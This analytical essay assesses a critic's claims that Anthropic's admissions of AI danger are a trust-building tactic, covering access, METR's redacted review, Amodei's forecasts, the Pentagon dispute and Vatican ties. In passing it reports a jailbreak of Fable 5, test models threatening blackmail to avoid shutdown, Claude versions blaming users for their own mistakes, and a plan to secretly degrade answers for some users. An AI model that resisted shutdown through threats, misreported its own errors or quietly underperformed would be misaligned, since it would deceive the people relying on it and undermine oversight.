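When Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, anyone who paid could run benchmarks on a model of the same class and look for mistakes. This answered much of the complaint about access that Malik had made two days earlier. The release did not help outsiders check the claims about hacking, because Fable 5 passed questions on that subject to a weaker model.

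Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that releasing such abilities safely would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Masnick reports that somebody found a jailbreak for Fable 5 almost immediately, a way to make the model do what its safeguards should prevent, and that Amazon told the government about it. On 12 June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both.

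Within days of the release, outsiders had tested one of Anthropic's safety claims, and the safeguards had failed at least once. Public access is useful because it allows such tests. Whatever its purpose, the April restriction had protected the company from this kind of embarrassment.

The reasons for the government's order are in dispute. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) drew on White House officials' comments to Axios and blamed a six-year-old grudge of the president's. The piece is openly hostile to the administration. Still, an order that may have been politically motivated is poor evidence that the models were dangerous. The models came back online on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Malik had died a week earlier, while they were still offline.

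### HAWK and the wider access tiers

On 28 July, Anthropic published a result from Mythos Preview itself that experts could check without access to the model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a method of signing digital documents intended to resist attacks by quantum computers. HAWK's designers had proposed it as a US standard, and it had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had yet deployed it. Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours while working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000.

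Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces that work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers could check Anthropic's reasoning themselves and had a strong motive to find a mistake in it. They withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

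Outsiders can't tell from the attack itself how much of the work the researcher did. But the attack was sound, and the people with the most to lose from it had accepted it within a day. Malik can't be blamed for failing to foresee this, but it shows that his prediction was wrong for at least one major claim about the model's abilities.

Anthropic meanwhile widened access to its Mythos models. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and the availability of Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws. On 6 October, the company introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work. All three included its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and the members of Project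 Glasswing moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

The number of insiders grew from about fifty organisations in April to about two hundred in June, and by October any qualified security team could apply. Anthropic still decided who qualified, but if it had depended on keeping sceptics out, as Malik thought, it would have had little reason to keep letting more organisations in.

### What METR saw and could not publish

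Malik's complaint that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word gained its strongest support in November. Anthropic had let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff put in roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

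METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

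Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered "most informative" for its conclusions. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

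METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk of misbehaviour by AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The difference between the two exercises doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive, because the November investigation dealt with how the company does its research, which is what its competitors would most like to know.

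Anthropic's August risk report is an even better example for Malik. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the one METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

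The figure of two mattered because it was close to Anthropic's threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

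Anthropic's public wording in August comes close to what Malik called "controlled revelation". The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched the company's central estimate, but it gave readers more confidence than the company had in private.

Malik suspected Anthropic of exaggerating its achievements to support a trillion-dollar valuation, but this error went the other way. In August, Anthropic had played down how fast its research was moving, when a higher number would have raised questions under its own safety rules. METR's work also doesn't support Malik's claim that the proof would fail if anyone examined it. METR examined the evidence, found several plausible interpretations for much of it, and still thought it supported a faster pace than Anthropic had admitted. The public had to rely on METR's judgement because Anthropic would not release the evidence.

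The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz took much the same view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, though he would have liked fewer of them. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could let legislators read what METR had to leave out.

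## Admitting danger as a way to gain trust

Outsiders had to take much of what Anthropic said about itself on trust, and Malik thought the company earned that trust by admitting how dangerous its products could be. He called this confession "inoculation against scrutiny" rather than transparency.

For this to work, the admissions would have to do the company little harm, because one that really hurt it would be good evidence of its honesty. The trust they earn would also have to spread to other subjects, so that someone who hears Amodei worry about humanity's survival becomes less curious about Anthropic's valuation or its progress on alignment.

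### Malik's quotations

Malik quotes Amodei three times. The two quotations from Amodei's essays are accurate, but in both essays Amodei objects to the style Malik accuses him of using.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains that he is not a pessimist and writes that most people underestimate both AI's benefits and its risks. Malik says such claims make Amodei a prophet of both catastrophe and salvation. But a few paragraphs later in the same essay, Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk as if they had to bring about the future single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks describing practical goals in religious terms is dangerous.

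Malik could have found better support in the same passage, where Amodei explains why Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits. One of his reasons is that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they praise their own technology, so he had considered how each kind of talk would make the company look. But his first reason is unrelated to image. He thinks market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can still change the risks.

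The "rite of passage" quotation comes from the opening of a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, Amodei warns against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way" and criticises people who used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Yet Malik is right that Amodei himself doesn't sound like an engineer, since he begins with a scene from a film about aliens and ends by imagining thousands of worlds facing the same test as ours.

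Malik is also right to pick out the word *inevitable*. Amodei writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and that stopping it is "fundamentally untenable". Like O'Sullivan's *manifest*, this removes a choice that readers might have wanted to discuss. But Amodei gives reasons they can dispute, mainly that other companies and authoritarian governments would carry on. He also says catastrophe is *not* inevitable.

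Malik doesn't mention what Amodei's essay says about companies like Anthropic. Amodei lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, admits that this is awkward for him to say, and warns that they could use their products to brainwash their customers. He thinks their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". That is an odd thing to write if he wants people to forget about scrutiny, though a company can ask for scrutiny while avoiding it.

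Malik's third quotation is less reliable. In his version, Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asks who elected Amodei, and Amodei gives a single answer that starts with his discomfort and ends, "No one elected me. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports two answers. Amodei first said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had "always advocated for responsible and thoughtful regulation". Cooper then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied.

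The missing sentence matters because Malik goes on to complain that Amodei admitted to having too much power and kept it anyway, when Amodei had just named something that could limit that power. Amodei can also point to two state laws that Anthropic supported and that passed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They mostly require AI companies to be more open about their own safety practices, which falls well short of the independent checking Malik wanted, but they give some of Anthropic's promises a legal basis.

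### Forecasts that can fail

Malik calls Amodei's predictions of catastrophe and salvation unfalsifiable. This is fair to the sentence he quotes, because it is hard to say what would prove that most people were *not* underestimating AI. But Amodei has made many forecasts with dates. The technology writer Ed Zitron, one of his harshest critics, lists a number of them in *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic* to show that Amodei can't be trusted, but the list also shows that people can check some of Amodei's claims. The table combines forecasts from Zitron's list with others from Amodei's essays and interviews.

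| Made | Forecast | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI will "really invent new science" no sooner than 2025, maybe 2026 | 2026 | Came true, for example with the attack on HAWK |
| October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, or much later | No deadline | Cannot fail as worded |
| February 2025 | 70–80% chance of very many AI systems much smarter than humans at almost everything | End of the decade | Open |
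| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, though Anthropic reached it soon afterwards |
| March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | About right at Anthropic, unclear elsewhere |
| 2025 | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | 2030 | Open |
| January 2026 | AI may handle most software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Almost due |
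| September 2026 | AI will have "quite scary" capabilities in six months to a year | September 2027 | Too vague to judge |

Amodei made the forecast about 90% of code at a Council on Foreign Relations event. When the six months were up, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the change had not happened across the industry. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the forecast, which it gave an F. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation used a more generous reading that applied the forecast only to Anthropic, and still didn't think it had come true seven months after Amodei made it.

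Amodei got the date wrong, but a few months later his forecast looked roughly right about the direction. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming for Anthropic's products at 90%. That same month, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the figure for the whole company was "pretty much 100%". Both figures depend on what Anthropic says about itself. But John Gruber, who had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that 90% might well be true of all the code written that day.

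Malik has a better case against the forecasts that Amodei hedges. Amodei says powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or much later, so nothing that happens in 2026 can prove him wrong. His definition of powerful AI is also demanding enough that people can dispute whether a model meets it. By December 2026, AI models had proved theorems that had been open for decades, one of the abilities he listed, but he also required powerful AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

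A forecast with a probability is different, because people can score it. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Amodei's 70–80% counts as 75%, he will score (1 − 0.75)² = 0.06 if such systems exist by the end of the decade and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.56 if they don't. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

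Some of Amodei's forecasts can be tested, but mainly by Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he set a goal for 2026 of training Claude so that it "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Outsiders can find individual failures, but only Anthropic can see enough of Claude's conversations to estimate how rare those failures are.

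CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that when *60 Minutes* suggested Anthropic's approach was safety theatre, Amodei answered that some things "can be verified now", while others would depend on the future. Separating the claims people can check from those they can't is more accurate than Malik's blanket charge.

### Misleading people with true statements

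Malik attributes the terms "controlled revelation" and "manufactured credibility" to unnamed "behavioral experts". Neither seems to be an established term in deception research, but psychologists have studied similar behaviour under other names, and their results give his argument some support.

Controlled revelation most closely resembles *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers et al., 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, mostly about negotiation. In one scenario, a seller knows that a used car sometimes fails to start. When the buyer asks about problems, the seller replies truthfully that the car started without trouble last week in freezing weather. In a survey of 184 executives, more than half admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations.

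Negotiators who paltered, meaning they misled others with true statements, tended to get better deals than those who were fully truthful, but they also risked getting no deal and damaging their reputations. They judged their own conduct less harshly than the people they misled did, because they focused on whether each statement was true, while the people they misled focused on the impression it left. People judged paltering especially harshly when it was a reply to a direct question.

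This closely matches Malik's description, and Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research is a plausible example. But the concept describes selective statements that hide bad news, and Malik applies it to a company that volunteers bad news. His own shortened quotation from *60 Minutes* also misleads readers with mostly accurate words, although he may have been careless.

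"Manufactured credibility" is closer to what lawyers and psychologists call *stealing thunder*, which means revealing damaging information about yourself before an opponent can. Kipling Williams and colleagues (1993) tested it in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. In the first experiment, 257 students read or heard a criminal trial in which the prosecution revealed a damaging fact about the defendant, the defence revealed it first, or neither mentioned it. The second experiment used a civil trial and 148 students. In both, the damaging fact did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first, apparently because this made that side more credible.

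Admitting something bad can make people trust the speaker more. But a study by Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed it out to mock jurors. If the same is true outside court, Anthropic's admissions should not increase trust among people who have read Malik's essay.

Other researchers have compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention arguments against the speaker's position. Daniel O'Keefe (1999) combined more than a hundred such comparisons, with roughly 20,000 people in total. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of about 0.08. Messages that raised an objection and left it unanswered were slightly less persuasive, at about −0.05. Advertisements were a partial exception, since admitting a drawback without answering it made the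 advertiser more credible but no more persuasive. Martin Eisend (2006) combined studies of advertising only and found that such admissions also somewhat improved people's opinion of the brand.

*The Adolescence of Technology* is the kind of message that answers the objections it raises. Amodei describes a danger, then sets out defences against it, many of which Anthropic is already working on. This is the more persuasive form, but the effect is tiny. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how persuaded people were (0.08² = 0.0064). The advertising studies also apply only loosely to Anthropic, because the drawbacks in them are usually minor and Amodei is writing about the end of civilisation.

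None of these experiments measured whether people who hear an admission ask for less evidence about something else, which is the effect Malik cares about most. The research makes the start of his argument plausible, but he has no evidence for its conclusion.

### When an admission is evidence

Economists have a way to work out when an act shows that someone is sincere, which Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He argued that employers could learn something about a worker from a degree even if the worker had learned nothing useful, as long as less able people found it harder to get one. Such an act is called a costly signal, and it works only if it would not be worth copying for an insincere person.

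Suppose that being trusted is worth *g* to a company, and that some act of openness would cost an honest company *h* and a dishonest one *d*. A company will perform the act if it gains more than it loses. Only the honest company will do so if *h* < *g* < *d*. In this invented example, trust is worth $100 million:

| Act | Cost to an honest company (*h*) | Cost to a dishonest company (*d*) | Who does it |
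|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding worried in an interview | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
| Opening all records to an independent auditor | $20 million | $300 million | Only the honest one |
| Closing for a year | $500 million | $500 million | Neither |

The audit would hurt a dishonest company more than an honest one because the auditor would find what it is hiding. The interview is equally easy for both, so watching it should not change how much people trust the company.

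By this standard, Malik is right about Amodei's appearance on *60 Minutes*. A cynical chief executive could have said the same things with no more to lose. The warnings don't seem to have put off customers either, since CBS News reported at the time that about 300,000 businesses were using Claude. But if Amodei so obviously had little to lose by making these admissions, a sensible audience won't be impressed by them. Malik has to assume that people overlook this, which the stealing-thunder experiments suggest is quite possible.

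More specific admissions do more damage to the company that makes them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that versions of its Opus model had threatened in tests to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. A company with worse results would have had more to lose by publishing them. But Anthropic said that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, so the news was hardly worse for Anthropic than for its competitors.

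Rogelberg reports that in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. The donation was about 0.005% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, and a company might give that much for purely selfish reasons if it expected regulation to hurt its competitors more than itself.

Calls for a slowdown are also weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. In January, Amodei thought even substantially slowing AI was unrealistic, but by September he was saying, "We need to slow down," according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If every company slowed down together, the leaders would keep their lead, so an insincere leader might make the same appeal. A company that slowed down alone would send a much stronger signal, because it would lose ground to its competitors.

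### The dispute with the Pentagon

Malik's essay doesn't mention Anthropic's most expensive act of principle, which took place more than three months earlier, in February 2026. One of his readers, however, asked whether that act was part of the myth-making.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon gave the company three days to accept its terms. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the government had never before applied to an American company.

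Amodei explained his position a few hours later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He worried that the government could buy data about Americans from private companies and use AI to analyse it all, which he said was legal only because the law had not caught up. He thought current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that one person in charge of millions of drones would have too much power. The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both restrictions in principle, but Amodei said its wording contained exceptions that made the concessions meaningless.

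His stand was narrow. He said that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the military wanted and was "not categorically against" autonomous weapons. As far as he knew, nobody in the military had yet run into either limit. He also said that Congress, not a private company, should settle such questions in the long run.

To decide whether the refusal was a costly signal, let *L* be what Anthropic could expect to lose by refusing, and let *m* be how much an honest company would value keeping its models out of such uses. A cynical company loses *L*, so *d* = *L*. For an honest company, the loss feels smaller because it avoids doing something it considers wrong, so *h* = *L* − *m*. The refusal therefore proves sincerity only if *L* − *m* < *g* < *L*, which requires the expected loss to be bigger than anything the company could hope to gain in reputation.

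A cynical company might well have refused the contract too, because the contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue and valuation. It was worth up to $200 million, or about five days' revenue, since by Zitron's account Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion in February alone. If refusing made a $380 billion company just 0.1% more valuable, its value would rise by $380 million.

However, Hegseth also threatened much greater harm. He said that no company with a military contract could do any business with Anthropic. That would have included Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Amodei replied that the law only stopped contractors from using Claude in their military work. Suppose there was a 1% chance that Hegseth would get his way and destroy the company. The expected loss would then be 1% of the company's $380 billion value, or $3.8 billion,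 on top of the contract. A cynical company would have taken that risk only if it expected a very large gain in reputation.

Amodei told CBS that the impact of the designation was "fairly small" and that Anthropic would be fine. If so, the refusal is a weaker signal of the company's sincerity, but he had reason to reassure customers whether or not it was true. The signal depends on how dangerous the refusal looked when the company made it, and a federal threat with a three-day deadline must have looked fairly dangerous. The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic's principles are more than advertising. It doesn't do much to support the company's other claims, because a firm can sincerely oppose mass surveillance and still exaggerate what its products can do.

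### Whether the warnings are marketing

Others also distrusted Anthropic's warnings. In November 2025, the company announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. He thought Anthropic was frightening people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. By June 2026, this charge was known as "doom marketing". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, among the critics. Huang called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". He also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that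 AI companies need.

Zitron goes further than any of them and calls Amodei a con artist. He argues that Amodei hedges his forecasts with words like "maybe", knowing that journalists will leave them out, and times the forecasts to help Anthropic raise money. In one of his examples, Amodei said on a podcast on 28 February 2025 that AI would probably overtake humans at almost everything by the end of the decade, and Anthropic raised $3.5 billion three days later.

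The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Zitron lists seven such statements between October 2024 and the end of February 2025, so a funding announcement on a random day would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling within a week after one of them. Amodei talks about AI so often, and Anthropic raises money so often, that many coincidences are to be expected. Zitron's point about the hedging is stronger. He also quotes a 2023 remark that fits Malik's argument, in which Amodei said people should judge companies by their incentives and not by their leaders, because "friendly faces can be misleading".

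A climate reporter's article in The New Republic compares Anthropic's proposals for regulation with the climate pledges of oil companies. In 2015, Shell, Saudi Aramco and others declared support for an effective climate agreement, and many oil companies backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. The companies later abandoned most of their plans. The reporter suspects that Amodei is also asking for rules he is unlikely to get while Trump is president. She allows that he may really believe his warnings, but says they give him a special authority either way, because if only the people who build AI understand its powers, nobody else seems fit to regulate it.

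This argument is close to Malik's and explains more clearly how the warnings could help the company. The comparison is flawed, as the article partly acknowledges. Oil companies accepted that their products were dangerous only after scientists had spent decades proving it, while Amodei has been among the people who have warned most loudly about his own.

Ben Thompson, a business analyst, took a different view in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, which he wrote shortly after Malik's essay, while Fable 5 was offline. He sympathises with the cynics but thinks Anthropic believes what it says. In his account, its leaders are convinced that they alone take superintelligent AI seriously, so they believe that whatever strengthens the company also makes the world safer. Thompson calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". For example, Anthropic began keeping all data from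 Fable 5 for 30 days, even from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it, but Thompson expects that it eventually will.

Malik finds this sincerity more worrying than cynicism, because people who are sure of their good intentions can excuse almost anything. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, described something similar when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Amodei has also talked about the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" on the company.

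Thompson's explanation fits the evidence better than Malik's or Zitron's. It accounts for both Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, which is hard to explain as pure marketing, and why the company's warnings so often suit its business. Malik's demand for outside evidence still holds under this explanation, since sincere people can be wrong about their own work.

Thompson also describes an admission that had the opposite effect to the one Malik describes, bringing Anthropic criticism instead of trust. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5 that it would secretly make the model less helpful to people developing advanced language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. People noticed the problem because Anthropic had disclosed it, and Thompson considers it the most controversial part of the launch. Anthropic soon changed the policy so that Fable 5 would openly pass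 such requests to a weaker model.

### Nietzsche and the trillion-dollar company

To support his claim that Anthropic uses morality as a weapon against stronger competitors, Malik quotes a passage about the "slave revolt in morality" from Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche argued that ancient nobles called themselves good because they were strong, healthy and successful. The people they ruled hated them but could not fight back. This suppressed hatred, which Nietzsche called *ressentiment*, eventually led them to take imaginary revenge by creating a new morality, in which the nobles' strength was evil and their own weakness became the virtues of humility and patience.

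Anthropic was no longer weak when Malik cast it as the resentful underdog and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the nobles. Around the time of his essay, The New Republic reported that Anthropic was approaching a valuation of $1 trillion, while OpenAI was worth $862 billion. Malik knew this, because he refers to Anthropic's "trillion-dollar story" in the essay. Anthropic also didn't have to settle for imaginary revenge, because it was competing with OpenAI for customers and, by that measure, winning.

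The comparison works better for 2021, when Anthropic's founders had just left OpenAI and had far less money. They may have developed their ideas about responsible AI partly out of rivalry with their former employer. But Nietzsche warned in the second essay of the same book against confusing a thing's origin with its current purpose. Petty motives also wouldn't make the founders' warnings about AI false.

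The ascetic priest in Nietzsche's third essay would have been a better comparison for Malik to use. The priest leads people who suffer and explains their suffering to them, and he has authority because they believe he understands it. Unlike the slaves, he has a strong will to power, which he satisfies through the people who depend on him. The comparison doesn't require Anthropic to be weak, and it fits the end of Malik's essay, where he calls the company a priesthood.

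## The White House and the Vatican

A priesthood needs people of standing to vouch for it, and Malik thought Anthropic had secured the two best in the world. "The President gives temporal legitimacy," he wrote. "The Pope gives moral legitimacy." He described Amodei visiting both, but when the essay appeared, Amodei had apparently never had a meeting of his own with President Trump or an audience with Pope Leo XIV. He had met two of Trump's senior officials, and one of his co-founders had spoken at the Vatican.

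### The April meeting

On 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, in the West Wing. Trump was not there. When reporters asked him about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

Trump's absence is a problem for Malik because this part of his argument depends on Amodei meeting the President in person. "When a CEO sits with the President, the photograph is the output," Malik writes, and he imagines Amodei in the Oval Office. There seems to be no such photograph from before 7 June, and no report of a meeting there.

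Malik also says the visit was not a policy meeting, because policy happens in agencies, but Axios' *Scoop* describes what looks very much like one. The Treasury and other agencies wanted to use Mythos Preview, partly because they feared criminals with similar tools could break into the financial system, while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain designation. The agencies disagreed, so somebody above them had to step in. A Trump adviser told Axios that everyone was complaining and that Wiles would hear Amodei out and "start to plot a way forward".

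One official saw the meeting much as Malik might have. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," the official told Axios, adding that it was working. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reports that Anthropic had also hired consultants with connections to Trump, so the company was trying to improve its standing in Washington. But Malik thinks a powerful witness makes people believe in the product, and in April officials believed in the model before the meeting took place. The government's cybersecurity agency and parts of the intelligence community were already testing it, and Amodei got his meeting because officials wanted more of it.

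Before then, he seems to have come closest to Trump on 15 July 2025, at an energy summit in Pittsburgh. Anthropic wrote that he spoke there, "joining President Trump" and other leaders, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Energy and Innovation Summit Brings Government and Industry Leadership to CMU* confirms that Trump attended. Speaking at the same conference as the President is a much weaker endorsement than sitting with him in the Oval Office. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two men first met one-on-one on 27 September 2026, more than three months after Malik's death.

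Malik expected the President's attention to keep regulators away. "You do not regulate infrastructure that the President has personally engaged with," he wrote. Five days after he posted this, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. On 17 June Trump had a working lunch with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and several other executives at the G7 summit in France, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Two days later Trump praised Anthropic for responding quickly to the export controls, saying it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

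### The invitation from Rome

On 25 May, Leo presented his first encyclical, which was about AI. An encyclical is a formal papal letter and among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. No pope had presented one in person before (National Catholic Reporter, 2026). Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its research into what happens inside AI models, sat among the cardinals and theologians and gave a speech.

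Malik writes that an audience with the Pope takes more than a meeting request, and asks, "So why go?" The Vatican had invited Anthropic. In *NYT*, a commentary on a New York Times investigation, the Catholic writer Hale (2026) relays that Cardinal Michael Czerny first invited Amodei, who declined, and that Olah went in his place. A chief executive collecting endorsements would hardly have turned down a seat near the Pope. There is also no report of Amodei having a papal audience at any other time.

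The Vatican half of Malik's account is more accurate if "Anthropic" replaces "Dario". The company had been seeking out religious thinkers for months. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) traces the contacts to an October 2025 email that introduced Olah to Charles Camosy, a professor of moral theology. Olah, an atheist, was "looking for Catholic voices". In December Anthropic hosted Brian Green, a technology ethicist at a Jesuit university, and Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley. Meetings lasting several days followed, some with leaders of other religions. When Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January, it listed Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, among the people who had commented on it.

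Malik called the papal visit "confessional cosplay", but confession came up at these meetings as a response to a problem with Claude. Anthropic's staff described versions of Claude's character that denied their mistakes or blamed the user. Some of the religious leaders suggested giving Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession, so that it could learn that forgiveness was possible. Green thought that a model trained on the internet might not know this. A company that only wanted to be seen with priests would seem to have little reason to discuss such a problem with them in private.

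But Hale's account also contains details that Malik could have used. Many of the scholars Anthropic asked for moral advice signed non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could say about it. An Anthropic executive took one group to an expensive restaurant in San Francisco, and participants went home with a handwritten note, a coffee mug and an orange-bound copy of the constitution.

### What Olah and the Pope said

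Olah opened his speech by saying that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, has incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He listed the need to make money and to stay at the frontier of research, pressure from geopolitics, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He said sincere people would feel these pressures too, so the world needed critics who did not share them.

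He asked for the Church's help with three questions. The first was how to share the gains with poor countries if AI replaces human labour on a very large scale, since a few wealthy nations develop most of it. The second was what a good life would look like for people and families once AI was everywhere. The third was what AI models are. His team kept finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and he did not know what that meant.

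Malik would probably have called this another easy admission, and it did little harm to Anthropic, which published the speech on its website. But even with this candour, Olah still asked for outside checks, from "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Critics can only do this if they know what is happening inside the labs, and Anthropic decides how much they learn about its own work.

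Leo was less supportive of Anthropic than a character witness would normally be. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) report in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’* that *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) repeatedly attacks the concentration of power and data in a few private hands. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on the encyclical, highlights its criticism of transnational companies that set the terms on which people can take part in public life. Leo told AI developers to slow down and called for outside regulation. He also wrote that making AI more moral is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He didn't name a company, but the criticism applies well to Anthropic, which had written a constitution for its AI.

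Leo went further than Anthropic on weapons. He declared it "not permissible" to leave lethal and irreversible decisions to AI, whereas Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the technology was not yet reliable. But Leo thanked his guest, Olah, by name and called it a great sign of hope that they could listen to each other despite their differences.

### The disagreement about consciousness

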